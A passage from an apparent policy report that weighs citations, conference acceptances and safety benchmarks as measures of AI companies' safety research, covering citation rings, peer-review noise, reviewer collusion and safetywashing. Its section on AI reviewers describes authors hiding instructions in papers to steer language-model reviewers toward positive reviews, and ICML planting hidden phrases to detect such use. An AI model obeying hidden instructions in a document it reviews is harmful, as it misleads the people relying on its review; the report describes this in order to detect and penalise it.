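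Clarivate excluded about 500 candidates over integrity concerns in 2022 and 2,400 in 2025, when it excluded more than one person for every three on the final list. Besides software, it relied on concerns raised by research institutes and national research managers, and on whistleblower tips that it then checked, according to its statement on the 2023 list (Clarivate, 2023). A regulator that wanted to use citations would need a similar operation, and the companies it regulated could afford to challenge every exclusion in court.

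Docampo's algorithm gives more weight to citations from reputable journals and institutions. An institution's reputation depends on citations from reputable journals, and a journal's reputation depends on citations from reputable institutions, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores settle. It counts only citations from mathematics journals, which excludes the carbon dioxide review. Docampo tested it on 150 winners of major prizes and grants and 150 researchers with more than ten highly cited papers each. The prizewinning group had 88 of the 100 highest scores, and the highly cited group had 95 of the 100 lowest.

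That is an impressive separation, but prize committees and the algorithm may both favour people at famous universities. The method would also be hard to apply to AI safety, where much of the work comes from young organisations and appears outside journals. It would initially give the largest companies a lot of weight and an unknown group with an important result almost none.

### Buying citations

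Some authors pay for citations instead of trading favours. Agricola and colleagues describe citation brokers who send anonymous emails listing papers and offering a "thank you fee", typically in cryptocurrency, for each citation. A colleague of one of the paper's authors received such an offer in the summer of 2024. The paper also quotes the fraud investigator Nick Wise, who has found Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram groups that sell citations, authorship and book chapters. These accounts show that a market exists but not how large it is, because neither buyers nor sellers have a reason to report a sale.

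Editors and reviewers can obtain citations without paying, because an author who wants a paper accepted has little reason to refuse the references they suggest. Retraction Watch investigated a computer scientist who in some years received more citations than Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited people in AI. Reviewers of papers that this researcher edited often suggested citing the researcher's own work.

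A large AI company could encourage citations by giving university groups grants, computing power or early access to its models. Many of the resulting papers would cite the company's work because the researchers had used it. The papers might be excellent, and nobody would have broken a rule. Giving this support would be more respectable than buying citations from a stranger, which would be foolish because the stranger could expose the purchase later.

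### How CIDRE looks for citation rings

In *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020) developed CIDRE, a method for finding groups of journals that cite one another too much, and applied it to 48,821 journals. Journals have a motive to do this because their impact factors depend on citations to papers from the previous two years. CIDRE therefore counts only those citations.

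CIDRE first sorts the journals into fields based on their citations to one another. Journals in the same field naturally cite each other, so a method that ignored fields would flag every specialty as a ring.

It then estimates how many citations journal A should give journal B:

expected citations = (A's outgoing citations × B's incoming citations × citations from A's field to B's field) ÷ (all outgoing citations from A's field × all incoming citations to B's field)

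Suppose A and B are in the same field, whose journals exchange 10,000 citations a year and have no links with other fields. The formula then reduces to A's outgoing citations times B's incoming citations, divided by 10,000. If A makes 500 citations and B receives 400, the expected number of citations from A to B is 500 × 400 ÷ 10,000 = 20.

Next, CIDRE compares this with the actual number. If A cites B 100 times, which would be very unlikely by chance, CIDRE marks the link as excessive. It uses a strict statistical threshold, corrected for the huge number of journal pairs. It also requires that more than half of all A's citations to B go to papers from the previous two years, because only those citations count toward B's impact factor.

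CIDRE then gives each journal two scores. The donor score is the share of its outgoing citations that go to others in the group over excessive links, and the recipient score is the share of its incoming citations that come from others in the group over such links. In the example, A's donor score is 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 and B's recipient score is 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25. CIDRE starts with all journals as one group and removes any whose scores are both below 0.15. Each removal can lower the remaining journals' scores, so CIDRE recalculates and repeats until nothing changes. Finally, it splits the remaining journals into connected groups and drops groups with fewer than 50 internal citations. A and B would remain as a suspected group of two.

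Kojaku and colleagues tested CIDRE on 22 groups of journals that *Journal Citation Reports*, the annual ranking by impact factor, had suspended for excessive citation between journals. CIDRE found 12 of the groups, 11 of them by the year of the suspension and ten before the ranking's publisher did. Three standard methods for finding clusters in networks found none. Some of the misses were due to gaps in the data. In one case, the suspicious citations came from two later-retracted papers that were missing from the database, and CIDRE found the group once Kojaku and colleagues added the papers back.

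CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that the ranking had never suspended, some of which look bad. For example, two surgical journals required authors to cite a reporting guideline published in a third, and the guideline's author was an editor of both the third journal and one of the other two. In 2019 the two journals cited the guideline 483 times. Without those citations, the third journal's impact factor would have been 20% lower.

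Other groups of journals that CIDRE flagged had innocent explanations. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes an annual bibliography of work on the Romantic poets, and the one for 2015 had 42 pages, 40 of them references. Without its citations, the impact factors of seven literary journals would have fallen by at least 57%. In crystallography, two journals asked authors to cite the paper describing the software they had used, which is ordinary good practice. Kojaku and colleagues recommend CIDRE as an aid to experts and warn against using it to make decisions automatically.

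### Why AI safety would look like a ring

Iztok Fister Jr., who helped develop another detection method, told Retraction Watch (2017) that there is often "a very thin line" between a citation ring and researchers in one field who cite each other because their work is related. The two would be especially hard to tell apart in AI safety, because the field is small and its authors often work together.

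Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom, using the broad definition of safety that Silva and Oduro later compared with their own. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. For the main analysis, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and labelled each as safety, ethics or mixed. In this group, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same category. For safety researchers, 73.5% of links were with other safety researchers.

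A few people provide most of the contact between safety and ethics research. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between researchers in the two fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than a split between safety and ethics. Path lengths are stronger evidence that the fields are separate. Only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

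Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, not citation, so their results can't show whether safety researchers cite one another excessively. But the results do show why a detector might flag these researchers for it. People who write papers together work on the same questions and know each other's results, so they cite each other often. Every joint paper also adds to the self-citations of all its authors. If a paper has ten authors at four organisations, a later citation by any of them looks like a citation between organisations.

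The results of a method like CIDRE would also depend heavily on which field it assigned the papers to. Suppose one safety team's papers make 400 citations, another team's papers receive 500, and 80 go from the first team to the second. If the software treats both teams as part of machine learning in general, with a million citations, the expected number is 400 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.2, which CIDRE would round up to 1. The actual 80 would far exceed that, and both teams would be above the threshold, with scores of 0.20 and 0.16. If the software treats their specialty as a separate field with 2,500 citations, the expected number is 80, the same as the actual number.

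Some safety topics are far smaller than that. The count of papers at the three leading conferences includes only nine on control in eight years. A tenth paper would cite most of those nine, and a reviewer would rightly complain if it didn't.

The test for recent citations would not help much either. Of the 2,328 safety papers in that count, 1,743 are from 2025 and 2026, so even honest authors mostly cite work from the past two years.

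Dense mutual citation in AI safety is therefore weak evidence of a ring. References unrelated to the text, like those in the carbon dioxide review, would be much better evidence, but someone has to read the papers to find them. A sudden change in citation patterns after a mandate took effect would also be informative, as it was in Italy, if the regulator had recorded the earlier pattern. Even then, the field's rapid growth would make it hard to tell what would have happened without the mandate.

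### Whether citations track reliability

Even if nobody manipulated citations, they would still measure attention, and a regulator would want to know whether that attention goes to true findings. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares citations of papers whose experiments were repeated in three replication projects, covering psychology, economics and the social sciences more broadly. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. The gap remained after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations of failed papers acknowledged the failure.

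Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. That would produce the pattern without cheating, because surprising claims attract citations and are also more likely to be wrong. The three projects covered a limited set of papers, nearly all on human behaviour, so the finding may not apply to machine learning, where other teams can often rerun the code. But AI safety also has many surprising claims about how systems behave, which may attract attention for the same reason.

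A correct proof stays correct, so citations in mathematics are better judged by whether they identify important work. Agricola and colleagues report that only five of the 89 mathematicians on Clarivate's 2019 list had won any of 29 major prizes, and that seven appeared in a database of retracted papers. The prize comparison is a little unfair because nobody on the list worked mainly in algebra or geometry, while prizewinners often worked in algebraic geometry or number theory, where citation counts tend to be low. Self-citation rates give a more direct comparison. The median mathematician on the list got 12.9% of their citations from their own papers, compared with 6.9% for the thousand most-cited authors in a database that mathematicians curate.

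A citation also isn't necessarily an endorsement. If a company published a defence against attacks on language models and ten other teams broke it, all ten would probably cite the paper. In a citation count, that would look the same as ten teams adopting the defence.

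## Machine learning conferences: acceptance as a mark of quality

Conference reviewers judge a paper before anyone has had time to cite it, so a regulator who counted accepted papers could use this year's results and wouldn't have to check whether researchers had traded citations. The three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each accept roughly a quarter of their submissions. But NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and both times each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

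### How a paper gets in

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS chose its papers in 2021. The other two conferences work in much the same way. Authors submit papers anonymously. Usually at least three unpaid reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10, where 6 is just good enough to accept. The authors have a week to answer criticisms, and the reviewers then discuss the paper. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The area chair can go against the reviewers but has to explain why. More senior chairs compare recommendations across the conference and settle borderline cases. In 2021 the process took four months.

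Submissions have since grown. ICML (2026) received 24,661, about twice the 12,107 listed in Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. The number of NeurIPS reviewers also grew, from a little over 8,000 in 2021 to 21,921 in 2025.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted papers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 414 | 24.7% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 25.6% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
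| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) cites the steady acceptance rate as a sign that standards have held, but if the average submission got worse, accepting the same share would mean accepting worse papers. ICML accepted twice as many papers in 2026 as in 2025, so a company that kept the same share of accepted papers would have doubled its count.

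The acceptance rate also depends on whether it counts withdrawn papers. The 27.4% that ICLR (2026) reports is a share of all submissions, including 5,042 that authors withdrew before a decision. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. If a regulator judged companies by their acceptance rate on decided papers, a company could improve its rate by withdrawing every paper with poor reviews.

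### The same papers before two committees

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked back at an experiment they ran as NeurIPS's programme chairs in 2014. They picked 170 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, without telling the committees.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
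|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees disagreed less often than they would have by chance, but their rate of disagreement was closer to chance than to zero. The 2021 figure also slightly understates disagreement, because Beygelzimer and colleagues counted 118 papers that were withdrawn after the reviews came out as cases of agreement. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

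Many of these papers could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, the chairs said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or an earlier paper with much the same result.

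A regulator that counted only the papers a conference selects for a talk or a special mention would get a noisier measure. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for such honours and the other chose 25, and they agreed on only three.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to reviewers' personal opinions. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

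In the 2014 data, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the organisers corrected for leniency, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Adding reviewers to each paper would help, but each one would help less than the last.

Both experiments are old for a field that has grown so fast. *The Review Lottery* (2026) instead estimates the noise from ICLR's reviews for 2017–2025. Its simulation of two committees with three reviewers each reproduces the disagreement that NeurIPS measured in 2021, which is some evidence that the noise isn't specific to one conference.

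### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether reviewers' scores predicted how often other researchers later cited the papers. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and for these the correlation was 0.22, weak but statistically significant. They concluded that the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

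Part of this contrast may be a statistical effect, because accepted papers nearly all have high scores and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range. A low correlation with citations also doesn't prove that reviewers misjudged the science. Among accepted papers, citations correlated more strongly with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25) than with their scores. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers would also find easier to use.

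For a regulator, acceptance is fair evidence that a paper isn't among the weakest, but much poorer evidence that it matters. High review scores add little to the evidence that it matters.

### What the noise does to a quota

A simple model fits the 2021 results closely. Suppose that 46 of every 100 papers have an even chance of acceptance by any committee, and the other 54 have no chance. Two committees would each accept 23 papers and would disagree on 23, as in 2021. Real papers don't divide so neatly, and a few would be accepted by almost any committee, but the model gives a rough idea of what a company with 100 safety papers could gain.

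| What the company does | Papers written | Submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits each paper once | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| Resubmits the rejected papers once | 100 | 177 | 34 |
| Submits each paper up to four times | 100 | about 300 | 43 |
| Writes 100 more papers like them and submits each once | 200 | 200 | 46 |

Four attempts get 43% of the papers accepted. This is less than the 68% expected from independent 25% chances, because the papers left after each round are increasingly ones that no committee would accept. Resubmission still nearly doubles the number of accepted papers without any new research. Writing another 100 papers would add slightly more acceptances but would cost about $60 million in staff time. Resubmitting costs the company very little, although outside reviewers would have to write at least 600 more reviews.

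Authors already resubmit rejected papers to other venues. At least 427 of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 eventually appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 72 of them to AAAI, another AI conference, whose deadline was six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions. Together, the 427 papers and those NeurIPS accepted made up half of that year's submissions. Some of the other venues were less prestigious, so a regulator with a long list of approved venues would count many papers that a regulator with a short list would not.

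A company may need to resubmit rejected papers to protect itself from bad luck, so resubmission isn't necessarily an abuse. Suppose a company writes 20 safety papers a year, of which ten have an even chance of acceptance and the other ten have none, and the law requires four acceptances. The company can expect five, but in 17% of years it will get three or fewer and miss the quota. If it resubmits the rejected papers once within the same year, it will miss the quota in less than 1% of years.

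ICML warns that noisy review scores can encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. In the model, each extra borderline paper adds half an acceptance on average. Cortes and Lawrence noted that some companies had begun to consider top-conference publications in staff performance reviews, and advised against relying on such counts, especially over short periods.

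### Limits on submissions

The conferences have begun to restrict how much authors can submit. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) announced a rule against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. Authors must treat their other submissions to the conference as prior work. If two are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, and the reviewers must get copies. These requirements give reviewers a good chance of noticing salami-slicing. The chairs can reject every submission by an author who breaks the rule.

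ICLR has had similar trouble. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that some authors submitted several slightly different versions of the same paper, occasionally using an AI system to help reword them.

For 2027, ICLR has capped submissions at 20 per author, a limit that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded in 2026. It also allows each author only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of submissions in 2026 were of this kind. ICLR rejected a quarter of them without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by authors on its programme committee.

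These rules would hardly restrain a large AI company, which employs plenty of qualified reviewers. If 100 of its researchers each submitted 20 papers of their own, it could send 2,000 to a single conference. ICLR also acknowledges that the rule for newcomers may tempt qualified researchers to sell or give away their names as co-authors.

### Reviewers who collude

In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a different way to get papers accepted. The chairs of a large AI conference, which he did not name, had uncovered a group of authors who arranged to review one another's papers. They shared the titles of their submissions and hid their connections. When the conference asked reviewers which papers they were qualified to judge, they bid on one another's, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then wrote glowing reviews and sometimes threatened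 honest reviewers by email.

Reviewers who collude exchange favours much as citation rings do, but they also harm people outside the group, because many conferences cap the number of papers they accept. Littman's account rests on an investigation that the chairs never published, so it can't show how common the practice is. He also pointed out that some countries tie promotion and pay to acceptances at particular conferences. A safety research quota would give companies a similar stake in acceptances.

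NeurIPS says that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. Its *Main Track Handbook 2026* allows the organisers to remove colluders from the reviewing system, reject all their papers, and inform their employers and other conferences. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) examines how to prevent collusion by assigning reviewers so that they never form a circle. For example, if Ann reviews Ben's paper and Ben reviews Carla's, Carla can't review Ann's. However, Carla could still repay the favour at the next conference.

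Anonymity probably prevents a good deal of pressure on reviewers. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. ICLR immediately received reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, many involving people from outside its community. It restored the scores from before the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair. It also banned offenders within its community and rejected their submissions.

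### AI systems as reviewers

When reviewers let AI systems write their reviews, an author can try to get a positive review by hiding instructions for the language model in the paper, where human readers can't see them. Under its 2026 policy, ICLR treats this as attempted collusion and holds reviewers responsible for any review that a model writes for them.

ICML used the same trick to catch reviewers. For the 2026 conference, some reviewers agreed to use no AI at all, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their writing. The chairs hid an instruction in every submitted PDF telling language models to include two phrases, which the chairs had drawn at random from a list of 170,000 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). A reviewer who gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases.

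The chairs found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The true number of violations was probably much higher, because reviewers could avoid detection by rewording the text and the detection method was public for most of the review period. Authors had nominated reviewers in return for having their own papers reviewed, and ICML rejected 497 papers, regardless of quality, because the nominated reviewer had broken the rule. Under a quota, a company could therefore lose an acceptance because one of its researchers had used AI to review somebody else's paper.

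ICLR was more cautious about AI-written reviews. It ran two detection programs on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both programs had flagged as entirely AI-written, but let the chairs judge their quality. It was stricter about references to papers that don't exist, which language models sometimes invent. Software compared the references in each submission with databases and the web, and at least three people checked every paper with suspicious references. ICLR rejected all papers confirmed to contain invented references. This check catches careless authors, but an AI-generated paper with real references would pass it.

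### The case for acceptance as a filter

Peer review stops a lot of weak work. In the 2021 experiment, 580 of the 882 papers, almost two thirds, were accepted by neither committee, including withdrawn papers. A company trying to fill its quota with poor papers would have to submit a very large number of them, which would annoy the field's most influential researchers. Reviewers also sometimes catch wrong proofs and faulty methods, which someone only counting papers would miss.

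ICLR gives two further reasons for reviewing papers. Authors who expect scrutiny have an incentive to make their work more thorough before submitting it, and acceptance gives people without technical training a sign of credibility when they must base decisions on research. A regulator with a small staff would often be in that position.

Most importantly, outsiders decide which papers are accepted, and a company can't choose its reviewers without cheating. If a regulator rejected a company's research as worthless, the company could accuse the regulator of bias or incompetence. That accusation would be harder to make against several conferences whose reviewers had no part in enforcing the law.

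A regulator could also use ICLR's records to see how many papers a company had submitted there. ICLR publishes rejected papers with their authors' names, so the regulator could tell whether 10 acceptances came from 20 submissions or 500. NeurIPS keeps rejected papers private unless the authors agree to release them, but a law could require companies to report those submissions.

### Work that conferences never see

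Reviewers can judge only what authors submit, and companies publish much of their safety work as technical reports, preprints or posts on their own websites. One reason is that review is slow. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model gains little from a decision four months later, when it may already have replaced the model. Anonymous review also suits some work badly, because a detailed report on a company's unreleased system identifies the company even if its authors remove their names.

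The criteria for acceptance exclude other useful work. ICLR's reviewers consider whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. Suppose a company uses the same careful method to test whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and finds that the latest one can't. The result is important, but neither the method nor the finding is new, so reviewers would have good reason to reject the paper. The company should still run the test, but under a quota of accepted papers it would get no credit.

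A regulator could count reports and posts as well, but then nobody outside the company would have decided that they were worth counting.

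## Capability work reported as safety work

Conference reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough to accept, but they aren't asked whether it is about safety. A regulator would have to decide that for every paper in a company's count, and the company could raise its count by relabeling capability research as safety research. The broader practice of presenting capability research or capability gains as safety progress, whether to a regulator or to the public, is called safetywashing. It doesn't have to involve lying, because a lot of research serves both purposes.

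### Research with two uses

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. The same method can make a model safer, by teaching it to refuse to explain how to make a poison, or more useful, by teaching it to write working code. A developer can put both kinds of comparison into the same training run, which would make it hard to say what share of the run was safety research.

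Research on other safety topics can also make AI products more useful. Interpretability researchers who learn how a model stores facts might be able to tell when it is lying, but they might also correct its mistakes and sell a better product. Robustness training that protects a model from malicious inputs can also help it handle typos. A monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's database prevents harm, but it also makes the agent more valuable because the customer can leave it unattended.

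The safety benefits in these examples are real, but a company would have commercial reasons to do all of this work even without a mandate.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily people can argue for or against treating a topic as safety research. It lists arguments on both sides for several topics, including adversarial robustness. One argument for including robustness is that it can improve without general capability, just as a person can become resistant to a poison without becoming more intelligent, or a program can survive malformed inputs without becoming faster or easier to use. Another is that attackers improve along with defenders, so more capable models won't solve the problem by themselves. One argument against is that self-driving cars are still rare because they aren't robust enough, so making them more robust would make them more capable. Another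 is that a superintelligent system would presumably not be fooled by tiny changes to an image, in which case ordinary progress would solve the problem.

All of these arguments sound reasonable, and a company's lawyers could use whichever suited the company. Ren and colleagues called them "dubious" and tried to replace them with a measurement.

### One capability score for each model

Ren and colleagues tested whether generally more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or resistance to attack. For their main analysis, they used 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects.

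They first put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate the others.

They then combined the 12 columns into a single number for each model:

capability score = w₁ × score on benchmark 1 + … + w₁₂ × score on benchmark 12

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of columns along which the models differ most, called the first principal component. With only two benchmarks that rise and fall together, both weights would be 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.42. In the actual data, the first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation between models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model for its time, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B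 scored −7.56.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model. Spearman's correlation compares the capability ranking with each safety ranking. It is 100% if the two are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. If two rankings of five models differed only in that two neighbours had swapped places, the correlation would be 90%.

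For comparison, the correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, is 81.5%. The average correlation between pairs of the capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
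| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Drawing correct inferences from sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
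| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. QuALITY, the most closely tied, comes from research on scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. ANLI and Human Jailbreaks both test adversarial robustness but differ in how closely they are tied to capability, so each side in the argument over that topic was right about some of the benchmarks.

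The results for ethics also depended on the benchmark. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may measure capability while tests of behaviour may not. They warn against relying on that distinction without checking.

Even the formula for a score can decide whether it measures capability. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model says it is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60% right, while another says it is 100% sure and gets 90% right. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is the sum of two parts:

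Brier score = calibration error + refinement

For these two models, the calibration error is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and refinement is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The first model's Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 and the second's is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so the overconfident model gets the better (lower) score because it is right more often. In the data on language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on calibration error alone. A company could therefore claim better calibration after only training a more accurate model.

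### What a high correlation does and doesn't show

If the correlation is high, a developer could probably raise its safety score by training a more capable model, so a higher score is poor evidence that the developer did any safety research.

Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a bias benchmark whose questions tempt models to rely on stereotypes. In its ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a model should say so. In the disambiguated version, the text does contain the answer, so it largely tests reading comprehension. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous version and 76.8% for the disambiguated one. BBQ included the disambiguated version for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that developers, including Google DeepMind, presented that version as a safety metric.

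A high correlation between a safety score and capability could also be a sign that earlier safety research worked. It doesn't show that the safety property is unimportant or that capability alone produced it. The developers with the most money may build the most capable models and also spend the most on safety training. Capability and safety would then rise together even if the safety training produced all of the improvement in safety. Ren and colleagues accept that a successful technique, once widely adopted, can make a safety score correlate with capability, and they suggest that researchers should then move on to other problems.

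The method also measures benchmarks rather than individual papers. Someone might invent a way to make small models more truthful and test it on TruthfulQA. A regulator couldn't determine from the benchmark's correlation of 81.2% across models whether this technique made the models more capable.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation of about zero. WMDP's large negative correlation is less surprising given that the benchmark is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, so a model can do well by knowing very little. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that people might judge OpenAI's GPT-5 less safe than its GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. If a regulator rewarded low scores on dangerous knowledge, the company with the weakest model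 could earn the reward without doing any safety research.

Rankings also ignore the size of the differences. If three models score 50.1, 50.2 and 50.3 on a safety benchmark in order of capability, the correlation is 100%, even though the most capable model scores only 0.2 points higher than the least capable. In the online discussion *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, one of the paper's authors agreed that targeted safety work could still produce comparatively large gains on such a benchmark, which would make the benchmark less open to safetywashing than its correlation suggests.

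### Is progress that comes with capability still progress?

The most natural objection to the whole approach is that a safer model is beneficial whatever made it safer. If a larger model repeats fewer medical myths than its predecessor, fewer patients act on bad advice, whether or not the developer called the work safety research.

Ren and colleagues don't deny this. They expect properties closely tied to capability to improve as models do, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. They point out that gains in capability also make a model more dangerous if misused, as the WMDP scores suggest, so overall risk can rise while truthfulness improves.

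The objection is good if a regulator wants to know how safe a product is. It is weaker for a research mandate, which is supposed to produce safety work that the company wouldn't have done otherwise. A company that was going to train the larger model anyway adds no such work by reporting its TruthfulQA score.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that capability and safety gains are only partly correlated. It reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than general capability gains alone would predict. A regulator can therefore reward safety work separately from capability work, provided it can tell them apart.

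### Follow-ups with newer models

The models in Ren and colleagues' study are now very old by the field's standards. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks to see whether benchmarks supposed to measure the same thing rank the models in the same order.

Two benchmarks for the same safety concept often produced quite different rankings, possibly because their designers defined the concept differently. A company that had to show progress on "bias" could therefore try several benchmarks and report the one on which it had improved most.

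Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ as the only bias score for recent commercial releases, so the 2024 warning evidently had little effect.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 76% with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels correctly, had a correlation of only 16%. Both scores come from the same answers, so whether R-Judge looks like a capability test depends on which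 score a company reports.

A program can also score well on F1 without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones. If a share p of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p). In R-Judge p is 52.7%, so this program scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models that produced valid answers, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

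Wang and colleagues' early results show how unreliable correlations from a few models can be. The correlation between R-Judge and another benchmark, AgentHarm, was −64% with seven models and 2% with 18. The correlation between specificity and MMLU fell from 85% with the first nine models to 16% with 20. Ren and colleagues' 26 models give more reliable results than seven would, but a regulator who relied on this method would have to keep repeating it with new models.

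### China's research threshold

None of these studies measures how much relabelling occurs when money depends on it. The best evidence comes from corporate tax. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines a programme that cut a company's tax rate if its spending on research and development reached a set share of its sales. From 2008, qualifying companies paid 15% instead of the standard 25%. They also had to pass a special audit and meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates.

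Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan, a taxable profit of 30 million, and research spending of 8.7 million. Its research threshold is 3% of sales, or 9 million yuan. If it reports another 300,000 yuan of research, its tax bill falls by about 3 million. It can do the extra research, or it can relabel 300,000 yuan of other costs as research.

Chen and colleagues had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. The number of companies spiked just above each threshold for research spending, which was 6% of sales for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. Normally, the number should change smoothly as research spending rises. Large foreign-owned companies, which had low tax rates of their own before 2008, began to cluster at 3% only after they lost those rates.

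To estimate how much the programme had raised reported research, Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the spending distribution that the threshold shouldn't have affected. They used this curve to estimate how many companies would have been at each level of spending without the programme, then compared those estimates with the actual numbers.

| Company size (annual sales) | Threshold | Increase in reported research in the affected range, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
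|---|---|---|---|
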